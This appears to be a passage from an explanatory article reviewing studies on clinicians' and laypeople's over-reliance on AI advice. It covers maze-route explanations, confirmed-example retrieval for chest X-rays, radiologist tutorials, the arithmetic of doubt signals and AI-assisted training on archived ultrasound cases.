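Participants had no correct labels to learn from, which is probably the most important difference from the mammogram experiment. If the AI called a bee *Andrena fulva* and a participant disagreed, nothing showed which of them was right. In the nutrition experiments, too, people learned a good deal whenever they got feedback with an explanation.

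Some explanations also increased over-reliance. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its prediction gave the same wrong answer 47% of the time. The share was 63% or 69% for people who also saw similar photographs, depending on how the software selected them, and between 45% and 48% for people who saw image patches. The over-reliance did not lower average accuracy in the final unaided task, but people could have learned something false about one kind of bee without a visible change in the average.

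### Making the answer cheap to check

The heat map experiments suggested that a picture exposes errors best when checking it is easier than solving the whole problem. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with mazes. In five studies, a total of 731 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right about 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route as a coloured line, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

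The line reduced over-reliance in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares. It made no difference in small mazes of 10 by 10, because people could easily find the exit themselves, and the researchers found no clear effect in medium-sized mazes. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help even in the large mazes, because users had to trace them square by square. People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

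Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the consequences of a mistake. This could explain why written rationales often fail to protect doctors from a model's errors. If checking a paragraph against a scan takes as long as reading the scan, a busy doctor may do neither properly.

In one small test, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this followed a wrong suggestion. But a real model that could detect its own errors this reliably would not make the wrong suggestions. Wrong diagnoses are also rarely as obvious as a line through a wall, although an outline that extends outside the skull would be.

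The maze studies measured people's decisions but did not measure what they learned. Making answers easy to check might reduce learning, because following a coloured line takes much less effort than solving a maze. The nutrition experiments suggest that this effort is part of what makes people learn.

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tests a way to make AI suggestions easier to check using confirmed examples. If the AI suggests a collapsed lung, the software shows four X-rays on which physicians have confirmed that diagnosis, and the user compares them with the patient's. Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, three with each kind of support. The table shows how often they were right. The bottom row gives their accuracy without AI on each group of X-rays, as a measure of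 how difficult the cases were.

| Support | X-rays the AI got right | X-rays the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confirmed examples | 69% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| No AI | 45% | 24% |

Physicians scored highest with the confirmed examples when the AI was right, but the 5-point lead over the diagnosis alone could easily be due to chance. The examples brought no visible benefit when the AI was wrong. Solomon and colleagues infer that physicians relied on their own expertise in those cases. However, as in the skin disease experiment with primary care physicians, unaided accuracy was so low that over-reliance might not show in the scores.

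Physicians who felt unsure of their final diagnosis were right about 30% of the time with confirmed examples and about 15% with the AI's diagnosis alone. This is limited evidence that examples would help trainees, because the physicians rated their confidence after seeing the AI's advice. Each kind of support may have left different people unsure about different cases. The experiment did not test the physicians later without the AI.

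Confirmed examples might still be safer than the similar photographs in the bee experiment. That software selected photographs that resembled the current one, so the examples could look convincing even when the label was wrong. Typical examples of the suggested disease don't have to resemble the patient's X-ray, which makes a mismatch easier to see. Comparing the two methods when the advice is wrong would test this.

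### Introducing users to the model's mistakes

Radiologists could also check advice more efficiently if they knew what kinds of mistakes a model makes. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (2024), Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues gave 20 radiologists and residents a tutorial on software that finds lung nodules and estimates whether they are malignant. The tutorial used three CT scans to show obvious cancers, false alarms and missed nodules. Half the participants also had to answer questions about the software and got feedback.

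On an 11-question test of what the software could and couldn't do, the average score rose from 5.7 to 8.6. The two versions of the tutorial worked about equally well. The participants then assessed seven scans, first alone and then with the AI, but this did not improve their understanding further. Seven scans is very little practice, but the result fits the tissue experiments by Vicente and Matute, in which many people noticed that the AI made mistakes without working out which cases it got wrong.

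The tutorial taught radiologists about the software, and the researchers did not test whether it made them better at assessing nodules without AI. Every participant had a tutorial, so we also can't tell whether it helped them reject wrong advice. With the AI's help, the radiologists made 100 correct follow-up recommendations out of 140, up from 94.

Half of the participants also saw each nodule's size, solidity, margin and location, and their trust in the software fell while they used it. Some had noticed that it gave similar nodules different chances of being malignant. Ewals and colleagues point out that this loss of trust may have been appropriate. Two expert radiologists had described the nodules by hand, so the descriptions were not the model's actual reasons, but users could still compare its estimates with them.

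### What a doubt signal tells the user

A tutorial describes a model's mistakes in general, whereas a doubt signal shows that a particular answer may be wrong. The yellow areas on the confidence map in the brain tumour experiment are one example. The value of such a signal depends on how much more often it appears with wrong answers than with right ones.

Suppose a weak model is wrong in 55 of 100 cases. Its display signals doubt in 80% of the cases the model gets wrong and 20% of those it gets right.

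| | AI wrong | AI right | Chance that the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 44 | 9 | 44 ÷ 53 = 83% |
| No doubt | 11 | 36 | 11 ÷ 47 = 23% |
| All cases | 55 | 45 | 55% |

Before seeing the signal, the user should expect a 55% chance of error. That chance rises to 83% when a doubt signal appears and falls to 23% when it doesn't. If doubt were equally common in right and wrong cases, the chance would stay at 55% with or without the signal, so the display would not help the user spot errors.

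A misleading doubt signal is worse than none. For example, an over-confident model could signal doubt in 20% of its wrong cases and 40% of its right ones. Of 100 cases, 71 might then have no doubt signal, and 44 of those (62%) would be wrong. Users who trusted the model when it signaled no doubt would follow wrong answers more often than if they chose at random when to trust it.

The weak model is not a good guide, even with the useful signal in the table. When the display shows no doubt, the AI is right 77% of the time, so a radiologist who would get more than 77% of those cases right alone should still trust their own reading over the AI's. A trainee who follows the AI only when the display shows no doubt would accept 11 wrong answers per 100 cases instead of 55, and so would learn from fewer mistakes. But those 11 would look as certain as the correct answers, and the signal would not give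 the trainee the right answer in the 53 doubtful cases.

When the model is strong, a larger share of the display's warnings are false alarms. If the model is wrong in five of 100 cases, the display warns about four of those and 19 of the 95 correct ones, so only 17% of the warnings point to a real error. Users who keep finding nothing wrong may start to ignore the warnings.

Some software hides some of its predictions, usually the least certain ones. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared this approach with showing every prediction to clinicians who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. Hiding some predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice overall but led to more missed diagnoses. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong, so software that hides a prediction should state clearly that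 the case still needs a full reading.

### Fitting these designs into a reading room

Radiologists work through long lists of scans and often don't find out whether their diagnosis was right. Withholding the AI's answer would be hard to sustain under these conditions because it deliberately leaves them with more work. A hospital could withhold the answer only from trainees, for a few cases per session, and show it once they have finished.

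Contrasting explanations may fit into clinical work more easily. They are shorter than ordinary ones because they leave out what the two options have in common, and participants in the exercise experiment did not find them more mentally demanding. The software would need data on trainees' typical mistakes, which teaching hospitals could collect by comparing trainees' draft reports with the versions their supervisors sign. But a contrast that makes a weak model's answer more persuasive could do harm, so hospitals should first test these explanations on cases the model gets wrong.

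Explanations that users have to explore themselves may help experienced doctors more than trainees. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested such a tool with clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics. Senior clinicians examined the underlying data much more thoroughly than junior ones. Seniors averaged 132 seconds per case with the AI and 114 without it, while juniors averaged 75 seconds with it and 111 without.

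The researchers compared the accuracy of five senior and three junior clinicians. With the tool, the seniors improved from 56% to 80%, while the juniors fell from 73% to 60%. With so few people, both changes could be due to chance, and they are changes in decisions, not in learning. But the time clinicians took suggests that juniors may treat an explanation as a way to finish sooner.

The lack of feedback may be a bigger obstacle to learning than the lack of time. People learned well in the nutrition and mammogram experiments when they could check their answers or the examples against the truth. The bee experiment suggests that explanations are a poor substitute for this feedback. In radiology, a biopsy result may arrive weeks later, when the trainee has forgotten the scan. Software could save the trainee's first reading and the AI's answer, and show both again with the result. A supervisor's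 corrections would arrive sooner, though supervisors can make the same mistakes as the AI if they have also seen its answer.

Training on archived cases avoids both problems, since the diagnosis is already known and no patient is waiting. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education*. Twelve trainees and twelve junior radiologists learned to recognise cleft lip and palate on fetal ultrasound scans. Each week for four weeks, they studied 20 cases and then took an exam with 300 others. Half of the participants studied with an AI that marked the relevant structures with boxes and suggested a diagnosis.

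Each exam included 100 new cases. Junior radiologists who had trained with the AI got 97.1% of these right, compared with 95.8% for those who had trained without it (p = 0.01). Trainees scored 90.9% with AI training and 89.5% without it, which was not a significant difference. On the other 200 cases, which were the same every week, the AI groups also found more abnormalities.

This is one of the few experiments to test clinicians repeatedly over several weeks, but each group had only six people, so one or two good readers could account for a gap of 1.3 points. Zhang and colleagues describe no exam before the training, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also varied the boxes and the suggested diagnoses together, and the boxes may have added nothing to what participants learned from the diagnoses.

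Their model was right about 99% of the time, so its suggestions were nearly as good as an answer key. Researchers could also use archived cases to test a weak model safely. They could let trainees study the model's wrong answers with different kinds of explanation, test them unaided a week later, and correct any learned mistakes before the trainees read scans for patient care.
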